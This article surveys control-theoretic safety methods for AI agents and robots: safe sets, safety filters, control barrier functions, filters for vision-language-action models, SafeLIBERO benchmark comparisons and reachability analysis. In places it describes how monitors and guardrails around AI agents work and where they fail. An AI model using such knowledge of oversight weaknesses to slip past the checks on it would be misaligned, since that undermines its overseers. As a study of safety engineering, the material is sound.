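# Control-theoretic methods for the safety of AI agents and AI-driven robots

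## Feedback, safe states and the AI systems they are applied to

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system by measuring its output and adjusting its input. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating up or down, which changes the next reading. This is called feedback, because the system's output affects its next input. Engineers use feedback in aircraft, power grids and factory robots, and over the decades they have worked out mathematical conditions under which such systems stay within given limits.

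Some generative AI models are now systems of this sort. A language model with access to tools can edit files, send payments or fill a shopping cart. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. A model that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, through tools or motors, and receives the results is usually called an agent. Training makes bad behaviour rarer, but Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that it gives only statistical assurance, since the training examples cover a small part of the situations that can arise. Control-theoretic methods treat the agent as an unverified component, called the nominal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and surround it with a smaller mechanism whose effect engineers can analyse.

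### The loop

An AI system that acts works in a loop. It receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next observation. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes this loop in engineering terms, with the language model as the feedback controller and the software around it as the plant, or the thing being controlled. Errors carry over from one turn to the next. For example, a robot that misjudges its speed takes its next picture from closer to the wall than it should.

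One example is a robot that is driving straight at a wall and can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second each second. Another is a shopping agent that must bring an overfull cart within a $50 budget. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop of this kind, in which the agent can remove at most five items before checkout.

The state is the set of facts that, together with the next action, determine what can happen next. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. A single photograph shows a robot's distance from a wall but not its speed, and the text of a web page may leave out a delivery charge. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action.

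| | Robot | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance to the wall *d*, speed towards it *v* | items and prices, removals left, whether the order has gone through |
| Observation | camera image or range reading | text of the web page |
| Action | acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s² | remove one item |
| Dynamics | laws of motion | the shop's software |
| Failure set (states that must never occur) | the robot has driven into the wall (*d* below 0) | a completed order above $50 |
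| Margin function (shrinks as failure comes nearer) | *d* | $50 minus the cart total, read at checkout |
| Safe set (failure is still avoidable for ever) | *d* at least *v*²/2 | carts that the remaining removals can bring to $50 or less |

Motors need fresh commands within milliseconds, but a language model may take seconds to answer. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) therefore recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits for a fast conventional controller.

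### States that are already lost

A system outside the failure set can look safe even when it can no longer avoid failure. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not crashed yet, but stopping before the wall would take a deceleration of about twenty times gravity.

For the small robot, the boundary is easy to compute. Braking at 1 m/s² from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2, so the robot needs 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s but only 2 metres from 2 m/s. If it is 6 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, it will hit the wall at 2 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The region from which the collision cannot be prevented grows with the square of the speed.

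The margin function describes only the present. Safety depends on the smallest margin the system will reach from now on if it is controlled as well as possible to avoid failure. Control theorists call this the safety value function. For a robot moving towards the wall, it equals *d* − *v*²/2, which is −2 metres in the case above. The safe set consists of the states where this function is zero or more.

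A shopping agent can lose in the same way, but less visibly. Suppose its cart holds five items at $20 and three at $16, for a total of $148, and it can remove at most five items. Removing the five $20 items leaves $48, which is within budget. If the agent removes a $16 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $52, which is over budget, even though that removal lowered the total and nothing has been bought yet.

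The aim is to keep the system from ever leaving the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a set as forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. This property depends on both the system and its controller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from control invariance, which requires only that some sequence of actions would keep the system in the set. The robot's safe set is control invariant because full braking is always available, but it is not forward invariant under an agent that accelerates regardless of the wall. It is forward invariant under a controller that brakes fully as soon as *d* falls to *v*²/2. While the robot brakes, *d* and *v*²/2 both shrink at the rate *v*, so their difference stays at zero until the robot stops at the wall. A calculation at the boundary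 of the set is therefore enough to show that the robot stays safe for all future time, and much of the theory consists of finding sets for which such a calculation succeeds.

### The safety filter and the guardrail that only blocks

A safety filter sits between the nominal policy and the world. Wang and colleagues describe one for vehicles, and Pandya and colleagues describe one for language-model agents. Both filters have the same three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and an intervention rule that determines what is sent to the motors or the software.

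Suppose the robot is 8.3 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the agent proposes to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. The monitor calculates that the robot would then be 7.9 metres from the wall but need 8 metres to stop, so the action fails the check. Under a switching rule, the fallback brakes at the full 1 m/s². Under a correcting rule, the filter chooses the acceptable command closest to the agent's own, a deceleration of about 0.25 m/s². Switching avoids intervening for as long as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce jerky motion when the agent keeps returning to the boundary. In the shop example, a filter would reject the removal of the $16 item and remove a $20 one instead.

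If the system starts inside a set of states that the fallback can keep it in, the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor, and the fallback's own actions pass, then the filtered system stays safe however bad the agent is. This guarantee assumes that the designer's model of the dynamics is correct. If the brakes deliver half the assumed force, the robot needs 16 metres to stop from 4 m/s, and the filter will intervene far too late.

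Most guardrails on language models consist of a monitor alone. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, sorts prompts and outputs into categories such as self-harm or hate speech, and the application blocks or flags any that match. Ramnauth and colleagues survey this and other approaches, including training, prompting and programmable rules around an application, and conclude that they largely treat safety as a property of single outputs rather than of the whole interaction. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, had already argued that detecting a hazard is not enough without a way to mitigate it. They imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Advice to take a bowl is harmless at first, but the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. A safety filter would let the chatbot keep helping but change its advice to recommend a microwave-safe bowl.

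Adding a recovery routine to an existing classifier may not be enough, because the classifier has to account for what the routine can do. A classifier trained to recognise failure one step ahead raises the alarm only one step before the failure, which is too late for any recovery routine to help. Pandya and colleagues found little improvement in simulated driving when they paired a classifier of this kind with a separately trained recovery policy.

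### When refusing to act does harm

Blocking an action means falling back to doing nothing, and whether that is safe depends on the system's dynamics. A chatbot can safely stay silent when a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, but refusing to steer a car at speed can be dangerous because the car keeps moving.

Stopping the car is not always safe either. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis halted in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights were out, forcing other cars to swerve around them (Newsday, 2025). Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but can request a confirmation check, and that it could not keep up with the requests (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze during an earthquake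 or a fire. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argued that the episode supported a change he had urged for four years, a minimum requirement for the "minimal risk condition". The driving-automation standard SAE J3016 uses that term for the condition a car should reach when it cannot carry on. The episode is evidence against treating a standstill as a safe fallback everywhere, but none of these sources attributes the problem to a safety filter.

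Baheri and Wei assume something similar for software. In their model, the agent can take a HALT action in any state where harm has not yet occurred. This action hands control to a human and ends the task safely. The assumption seems reasonable for an agent that works on files. It would not hold in the simulated shop, where checkout happens after a fixed window for changes and an agent that halts leaves the cart over budget.

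### What changes between robots and software

For a robot, physics provides equations of motion and a measurable distance from danger. Wang and colleagues model a small car with five numbers (two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate), specify how each changes with the controls, and measure the car's distance from the edge of the track in metres. But a vision-language-action (VLA) model has to infer the state from camera images alone, and people near the robot follow no known equation. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that designers have traditionally assumed the worst about what those people will do, which makes the robots overcautious.

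Actions in a digital workflow are discrete, so a deletion or a click can't be scaled down, and some actions, like wiring a payment, are irreversible. The state is partly hidden, and the agent's record of it is the entire transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer selects, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory. They use logs to estimate how often each type of tool call leads from one combination of facts to another. The analysis assumes that these facts and the chosen action are enough to predict the next combination, so the guarantee is weaker if the engineer overlooks an important fact.

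There is often no agreed measure of distance to harm either. Being $3 under budget is a distance of sorts, but it is hard to say how far an agent is from leaking a password. Baheri and Wei use the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. *SafeMCP* (2026), a filter for tool-using agents, labels the predicted next state safe, unsafe or critical, where critical means that some tool would lead from that state to an unsafe one. Pandya and colleagues take their distances from simulators, which they list as a limitation because many digital settings lack a reliable simulator.

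One convenience of software is that agents routinely log their states, actions and outcomes, and that a file system responds to "delete" the same way whichever model issued the command. A filter built on those responses can stay in place when the operator replaces the model, which may happen every few months.

### How control theory came to generative AI

Feedback devices such as the steam engine governor existed before the theory of feedback. According to Ames and colleagues, the mathematics of safe sets dates to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the conditions under which a dynamical system never leaves a set. Other mathematicians rediscovered these conditions around 1970. The term "safety" in this sense came from computer science, where Leslie Lamport used it in 1977 for the requirement that a program never do certain bad things, as opposed to liveness, the requirement that good things eventually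 happen. Control theorists had mostly studied stability, which is closer to liveness, until the rise of autonomous machines led them to study safety as well. Their methods can also be applied to software agents.

Robotics contributed the concept of an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defined as a state from which every possible future trajectory ends in a collision. Researchers later developed safety filters for vehicles and walking robots. Many of these filters use control barrier functions, which extend Nagumo's condition from the boundary of the safe set to its interior.

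Bajcsy and Fisac drew up a roadmap in 2024 for applying this work to generative AI. The proposals made in 2025 vary in ambition. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) seek a general theory, which they call "data control". They concede that direct transfer is hard because control theory analyses systems with explicit equations, whereas a neural network encodes its behaviour implicitly, and that even a term like stability needs a new definition. Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, first released in February 2025, borrows from signal processing to recast safety problems as statistical tests. Pandya and colleagues built a working filter, ReGuard, and tested it on language-model agents in simulation.

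### Where one can intervene

People can first intervene before the loop starts, when they write the constraint. A filter enforces only the constraint people give it, so a $50 spending limit does not stop an unwanted purchase that costs less. During the decision step, engineers can push the model towards different outputs by changing its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. This requires access to the model's internals, which an external filter does not need.

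A gate can admit or reject an action the agent proposes, and a safety filter can also replace it. An alarm runs alongside the loop and compares a statistic of the system's behaviour with a threshold, as in Chen's tests, but it changes nothing until a person or another component responds. The most drastic measure is to switch control from the agent to a fallback policy. Engineers have long done this with the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified controller with a simpler trusted one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that depend on such a fallback by the set of states in which each does not intervene in the nominal policy's actions.

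## Correcting a robot's commands with control barrier functions

Many robot safety filters use a control barrier function (CBF) to determine how much of each command to keep. A CBF is a function of the robot's state that is positive inside the set where the robot must stay and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast the CBF's value may fall, and the limit tightens as the value nears zero.

### The barrier condition

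The theory covers systems whose dynamics have the form

*x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *x* is the state, *x*′ is its rate of change and *u* is the command. The term *f* describes how the state drifts when the command is zero, and *g* describes how strongly the command acts on it. The designer picks a smooth function *h*(*x*) that is zero or more on the set that the robot must not leave and negative elsewhere. Its rate of change is

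*h*′ = ∇*h* · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h* · *g*(*x*)*u*

where the gradient ∇*h* lists how much *h* changes with each component of the state. The barrier condition is

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant, measured per second.

On the edge of the set, *h* is zero, so the condition requires *h*′ ≥ 0 (Nagumo's condition) and the state cannot cross. Inside the set, *h* may shrink, but at a rate of at most α*h*. It never reaches zero, because the derivative of *h*e^(αt) is (*h*′ + α*h*)e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never decreases, so *h*(*t*) is at least *h*(0)e^(−αt) and the set is forward invariant. If a disturbance pushes the system out, *h* is negative and the condition requires it to rise, so the filter steers the system back toward the set.

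The definition also requires that, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. A function that measures distance correctly can still fail this requirement.

Suppose a robot accepts speed commands and must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall. If *d* is its distance from the wall and *u* is its speed towards it, then *h* = *d* − 0.2 and *h*′ = −*u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. If α is 1 per second and the robot is half a metre from the wall, *h* is 0.3 metres and the speed limit is 0.3 m/s, so the filter cuts a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s. A second later, *h* has fallen to about 0.11 metres and the limit to about 0.11 m/s. The robot keeps slowing as it approaches the 0.2-metre line and doesn't cross it. A larger α would let it approach faster and slow down later.

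Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 cm. The filter keeps the measured distance at 0.2 metres or more, so the true distance can fall to 0.15 metres. If the designer knows that the error is at most 5 cm, raising the limit to 0.25 metres restores the margin. Without a known bound on the error, the filter can't guarantee any minimum distance.

### The nearest allowed command

A robot that moves in several directions usually has many commands that satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the nominal policy's command *u*ₙ:

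minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖² subject to ∇*h* · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h* · *g*(*x*)*u* ≥ −α*h*

This is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle in milliseconds or less. A single constraint divides the space of commands with a flat boundary. If the nominal command is on the allowed side, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter moves it perpendicularly onto the boundary, which changes only the part that drives the robot towards the obstacle. If the nominal command in the example is 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s along it, the filter reduces the robot's speed towards the wall to 0.3 m/s without changing its speed along the wall.

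Computers issue commands at intervals and hold each one until the next. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use the discrete-time version of the condition:

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(this step), with γ above 0 and at most 1

After *t* steps, at least (1 − γ)^t of the original margin remains. In the wall example, steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.1 give the same limit of 0.3 m/s. The length of the step matters because the continuous condition holds only at the instant the controller evaluates it. A robot that held the 0.3 m/s command for more than a second would cross the line.

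### AEGIS, step by step

In the wall example, the hazard and its position are already known. A VLA receives only images and an instruction, so a filter for it has to find the hazard first. In *VLSA* (December 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues present AEGIS, a filter that does this without retraining the VLA. They describe it as the first to integrate CBFs into VLA models.

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
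2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, finds that phrase in the image. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
3. Depth readings from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
4. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
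5. The program places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and takes *h* to be the signed distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. While *h* is positive, the plane separates the two. The plane can turn as the gripper moves, which avoids needless detours.
6. At each control step the QP corrects the VLA's command for the gripper's velocity and rotation.

AEGIS uses α = 10 per second and sends 20 commands per second, so a single step may use up about half of the remaining margin. Solving the QP takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

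To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. They took 16 tasks from four suites and added everyday objects as obstacles. Each task has two levels, with the obstacle near the target object in Level I and in the robot's path in Level II. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. A collision does not end the episode, so a robot can knock something over and still complete its task.

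The nominal policy was π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. A second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, was another unfiltered baseline. Each cell below gives the figures for OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 alone and π0.5 with AEGIS, in that order.

| Suite | Episodes without a collision (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation only** | | | |
| Spatial | 12.8 / 15.3 / 75.5 | 35.8 / 59.8 / 73.3 | 238.1 / 201.7 / 188.2 |
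| Goal | 25.0 / 23.8 / 81.5 | 22.5 / 54.3 / 75.3 | 255.6 / 210.3 / 179.6 |
| Object | 17.3 / 23.0 / 74.8 | 29.5 / 53.8 / 80.3 | 257.4 / 223.0 / 201.3 |
| Long | 5.5 / 12.8 / 79.6 | 3.5 / 35.8 / 43.8 | 541.5 / 478.0 / 480.1 |
| Average | 15.1 / 18.7 / 77.9 | 22.8 / 50.9 / 68.1 | 323.2 / 278.2 / 262.3 |
| **Translation and rotation** | | | |
| Spatial | 8.3 / 14.0 / 68.0 | 36.5 / 59.3 / 68.5 | 235.1 / 199.5 / 194.9 |
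| Goal | 19.5 / 20.0 / 76.5 | 24.3 / 60.0 / 82.8 | 249.0 / 199.7 / 166.3 |
| Object | 11.5 / 18.0 / 71.3 | 28.8 / 57.5 / 72.5 | 259.9 / 223.5 / 214.2 |
| Long | 6.0 / 16.5 / 59.8 | 15.3 / 54.3 / 46.3 | 511.7 / 420.5 / 455.1 |
| Average | 11.3 / 17.1 / 68.9 | 26.2 / 57.8 / 67.5 | 313.9 / 260.8 / 257.6 |

(The 11.3% in the last row is the mean of the four suites. Hu and colleagues print 5.7%, which does not match their own rows.)

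The filter roughly quadrupled the share of collision-free episodes. Task success also rose because, Hu and colleagues explain, the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the target. Success fell only in the Long suite with rotation, from 54.3% to 46.3%. These tasks chain several sub-goals, so the filter has more chances to push the robot off course.

Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka Panda arm, on two tasks with two obstacle levels each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles, and the filtered one avoided them. They present these results as video, without collision rates, so the tests show that the pipeline runs on hardware but not how often it avoids collisions.

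### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle, assuming that the system has identified the right hazard and that each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. In their simulation, 31% of episodes with rotation enabled contained a collision, which is consistent with the proof because these assumptions can fail.

Either assumption can fail in the first four steps. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may find the wrong carton. Discarding a fifth of the points makes the fit robust to stray depth readings, but it can also cut off a handle or the neck of a bottle, which makes the ellipsoid too small. Hu and colleagues list all three among the causes of the remaining collisions. They also plot *h* over time and present its staying positive as empirical support for the theory. This is weak evidence of safety because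 AEGIS computes *h* from the estimated ellipsoids, so *h* can stay positive during a collision if an ellipsoid is too small.

The theorem also covers only the obstacle that the model identified. SafeLIBERO designates one hazard object in each scene, so the benchmark barely tests this restriction. A scene with many obstacles, such as a cluttered kitchen counter, would test it more.

Finally, AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm, the elbow and whatever the gripper is carrying can still hit the obstacle. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reran AEGIS with the true name of the obstacle, and collisions still occurred in 27% of episodes. It also changed how collisions were counted and the control rate, so the result does not isolate the effect of naming errors, but it suggests that better naming alone would not prevent most of the collisions.

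### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of an episode, because the vision-language model is too slow to run in the control loop. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that avoids the slow model. A VLA is a transformer, a network whose "attention heads" weigh how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. The paper finds that one head in π0.5 reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. KNOWS reads this head at every step, exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle. A fast tracker updates the objects' positions, and a single QP includes one constraint per obstacle.

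Park, Zhang and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS that fixes its obstacle at the start and takes it from the simulator's own data, so it never misidentifies one. Averaged over the four suites, KNOWS collided in about 27% of the episodes with a moving obstacle, compared with 71% for the fixed filter. With static obstacles, KNOWS collided somewhat more often than the fixed filter, in 24% of episodes compared with 18% at Level I and 31% compared with 24% at Level II. The whole wrapper takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

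*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps AEGIS's method of finding the hazard, then follows the hazard with optical flow, which tracks small patches from one image to the next and takes little computation. The filter also guards five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. Over six simulated conditions, one of them with a stationary hazard, collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, and episodes that were both successful and collision-free rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, the SO-101, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. This is a small sample, but one of the few counts from real hardware in this literature.

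Agarwal and Raghunathan make clear that their guarantee assumes a fixed hazard, exact geometry and continuous control, none of which the deployed system has. The system updates the hazard's position every fifth step. At the benchmark's speed of 5 cm per second, the hazard can move more than a centimetre between updates, and the barrier condition doesn't account for that motion. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the drop in collisions as an empirical result.

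### Protecting the whole arm and what it carries

Wilkinson and colleagues replaced the ellipsoids with a map of occupied space. Their filter, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation in the free space between them. The solution is smooth, zero on every obstacle and positive in between, like the temperature in a room that is heated throughout but has its surfaces held at zero degrees. This gives one barrier function for the whole scene, whatever the shapes in it.

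The filter cannot check every point on the arm, so it checks sample points at a fixed spacing and enlarges the obstacles by that spacing. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues prove that keeping the sample points out of the enlarged obstacles keeps the arm's entire surface clear of the real obstacles (*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, 2026). When the gripper picks something up, VLPSA adds sample points on a box around the object, and the same proof covers the object as long as it stays inside the box. *WBAG* (2026) also protects the whole arm and a held object, using a geometric model of each.

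On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same conditions. Most of the gain came from protecting the held object as well as the arm. Without the extra points for the held object, VLPSA avoided collisions in only 76.7% of episodes, even though it still protected the whole arm.

Because it was more cautious, VLPSA completed fewer tasks than AEGIS (55.5% versus 68.1%). In the Object suite it completed only 39.0%, less than the unfiltered policy's 49.5%. Overall, the share of episodes that were both successful and safe was nearly equal, at 52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS. So VLPSA mostly turned episodes with collisions into harmless failures. That tradeoff is good when the robot works near a person, but perhaps not when the only risk is knocking over a cereal box or similar object.

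Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a Franka FR3 arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The barrier function stayed positive throughout the trial they show, but they report no success or collision rates.

### Correcting the plan before it is finished

A filter that checks one command at a time intervenes late, when the obstacle is already close. But π0.5 produces ten actions at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten rounds, a process called flow matching. English and colleagues apply the barrier condition during this process. After each round, their method adds up the planned velocities to predict the gripper's path, checks the discrete-time condition along all of it, and makes the smallest correction to the ten actions that satisfies the condition. The next round starts from the corrected plan, so the model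 can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

They report 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success on SafeLIBERO. In the Long suite, task success was 76.75%, against 43.75% for AEGIS. This fits their explanation that late corrections accumulate over a long task and carry the policy away from the situations in its training data. However, the filter still models only the gripper's position. In one scenario in the Object suite, collision avoidance was 46%, against 78% for AEGIS.

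### Whether the scores are comparable

All of these filters have been tested on SafeLIBERO, but they shouldn't be ranked by their reported scores. In the table, the score for AEGIS alone ranges from 64.7% to 77.9%, depending on who ran it and how.

| Filter on π0.5 | Run by | No collision (%) | Task success (%) | Both (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Hu and colleagues | 77.9 | 68.1 | not given | translation only |
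| AEGIS | Hu and colleagues | 68.9 | 67.5 | not given | translation and rotation |
| AEGIS | Wilkinson and colleagues | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 | true obstacle names, new collision count, 100 commands per second |
| VLPSA | Wilkinson and colleagues | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 | true obstacle names, new collision count, 100 commands per second |
| Correction during generation | English and colleagues | 82.8 | 81.6 | not given | obstacle positions from the simulator |
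| AEGIS | Park, Hong and colleagues | 64.7 | 62.8 | 47.2 | 10 episodes per scenario instead of 50 |
| AEGIS with route guidance | Park, Hong and colleagues | 69.1 | 65.0 | 49.7 | 10 episodes per scenario instead of 50 |

English and colleagues compare their method with AEGIS figures that match Hu and colleagues' translation-only results. But English and colleagues' filter read obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find obstacles with cameras. Their robot also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes in the Object suite after 300 steps, whereas English and colleagues report a mean of 484 steps for one scenario in that suite. Correcting the plan during generation may well be better, as the large gain on long tasks suggests, but the easier conditions could explain the whole five-point lead in collision avoidance.

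Studies even define a collision differently. The simulator detects contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object, so it can report a collision between two objects that are not touching. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude such cases. Comparisons are reliable only when one group ran both filters under the same rules.

### When no command is allowed, or none makes progress

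For a robot that takes speed commands near a fixed obstacle, the QP always has a solution, because standing still makes *h*′ zero, which satisfies the condition whenever *h* is zero or more. If the obstacle moves, the QP may have no solution.

Suppose a cart approaches the robot from the example at 0.4 m/s. Then *h*′ = −*u* − 0.4, and with α = 1 and *h* = 0.3 the condition becomes *u* ≤ −0.1, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. If there is a second wall behind it and the margin on that side is 5 cm, the second constraint limits its retreat to 0.05 m/s. No command satisfies both constraints, so the QP is infeasible. Motor limits can also make the QP infeasible, even with a single obstacle. If the cart comes at 0.9 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.6 m/s, which is impossible if its top speed is 0.5 m/s. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge such a limit on the obstacle speeds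 that VLPSA can handle.

The designer has to decide what the robot does when the program finds no safe correction. KNOWS stops the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter logs the event and executes the VLA's original command, so it gives no protection in those states. Stopping seems the better default for an arm above a table, though it would not save the robot in front of the cart.

Actuator limits also affect the choice of *h*. For the robot in the previous section, which took acceleration commands, *h* = *d* is not a valid barrier function. The rate of change of *d* depends only on the current speed, so no acceleration can affect it at that instant. The function *h* = *d* − *v*²/2 works because it includes the braking distance. When the robot is moving towards the wall, the condition limits its acceleration to at most α*h*/*v* − 1, which full braking at 1 m/s² always satisfies. At 8.3 metres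 from the wall and 4 m/s, *h* is 0.3 metres, and the filter brakes at 0.25 m/s² with α = 10 or 0.925 m/s² with α = 1. Engineers can write down such a function by hand for a simple robot, but for harder systems they compute or learn the safety value function instead.

Most of the VLA filters avoid this problem by assuming that the arm moves at the commanded velocity. This is reasonable if a fast low-level controller tracks the commands closely. Park, Zhang and colleagues note that any tracking error weakens the guarantee, but do not calculate by how much.

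A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If the goal lies directly behind a box and the VLA keeps commanding the arm straight ahead, the nearest allowed command is a slower one in the same direction, so the arm creeps up to the box and stays there. Engineers call this deadlock. If the VLA commanded the arm at an angle, the filter would keep the sideways part of the command and the arm would slide past the box. But when the command is straight ahead, the QP adds no sideways motion, because that would take the result further from the VLA's command. Forward invariance does not rule out deadlock, since a robot that stops in a safe position and never moves again still satisfies it.

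In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the filter a route. They predict the robot's path from the VLA's ten planned actions. If an obstacle blocks the path, they generate one route to the left and one to the right, each with points for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. They choose between the routes using a score based on clearance, progress, length and deviation. The QP's objective then favors commands that head for the next point, while the barrier condition remains a hard constraint.

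Safe successes rose only slightly, from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%. The percentages imply about 320 episodes per method, so the difference is roughly eight episodes and could easily be due to chance. In the Goal suite, the route lowered safe successes from 73.8% to 67.5%. The diagnosis of deadlock is convincing, but the experiment is too small to show that this remedy works.

A robot that gets around the obstacle may still fail afterwards. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm to heights that were rare in π0.5's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and did not recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

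### Training the constraint into the model

The alternative to a filter is to train the VLA to avoid collisions itself. SafeVLA (2025) does this with constrained reinforcement learning. The policy learns by trial and error to maximize task reward while keeping its average collision penalty below a limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) runs the trials in a world model, here a video generator that predicts the camera image after each action. One network estimates from the predicted images whether the task succeeded, and another estimates the probability of contact. The weight on the collision penalty rises while the average estimated penalty is above its limit and falls while it is below.

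The SafeDojo experiments compared these methods on OpenVLA-OFT after fine-tuning it on collision-free demonstrations. The figures are the percentages of episodes that succeeded without a collision.

| Method | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| The same model with AEGIS | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 49.6 |

AEGIS made this model worse, cutting its task success at Level I from 52.1% to 32.4%. This is plausibly because the fine-tuned model had already learned to go around obstacles, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent but still disturbed the model's movements. The result calls for some caution because the developers of a competing method ran the test, but it suggests that a filter does not help every policy as much as it helped π0.5.

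SafeDojo's advantage almost disappeared at Level II, where the obstacle placements were not in its training data. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a larger simulated benchmark, likewise found that more varied training data makes behaviour safer but does not eliminate failures. SafeDojo limits only the average cost, which permits some collisions, and it applies that limit to costs that a network estimates from imagined video. A barrier function's guarantee applies to each episode, provided that the geometry is right and the QP has a solution. However, a trained policy needs no depth cameras or obstacle names when it runs, and it can learn to plan around an obstacle from the start.

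Engineers can use both training and a filter, and each offsets a weakness of the other. Training can reduce how often the filter has to intervene, and the filter can account for a hazard that someone designates only after training. The AEGIS result on OpenVLA-OFT suggests that engineers should then train the policy with the filter in place.

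## Detecting failures that can no longer be avoided

For a robot approaching a wall, an engineer can calculate the braking distance by hand and build a barrier function from it, but there is no known formula like that for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for finding the states from which failure is certain, whatever the controller does next. It is named after the differential equation that the solution satisfies in continuous time, but it has a simpler form for robots that act in discrete steps.

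### The safety value function

Let ℓ(*s*) be the margin function, which is negative once the system has failed. Starting from state *s* and following a policy π, the system passes through the states *s*₀ = *s*, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The safety value function is

*V*(*s*) = max over π of ( min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) )

The minimum selects the worst moment of a run, and the maximum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. As before, the safe set contains all states where *V* is at least zero.

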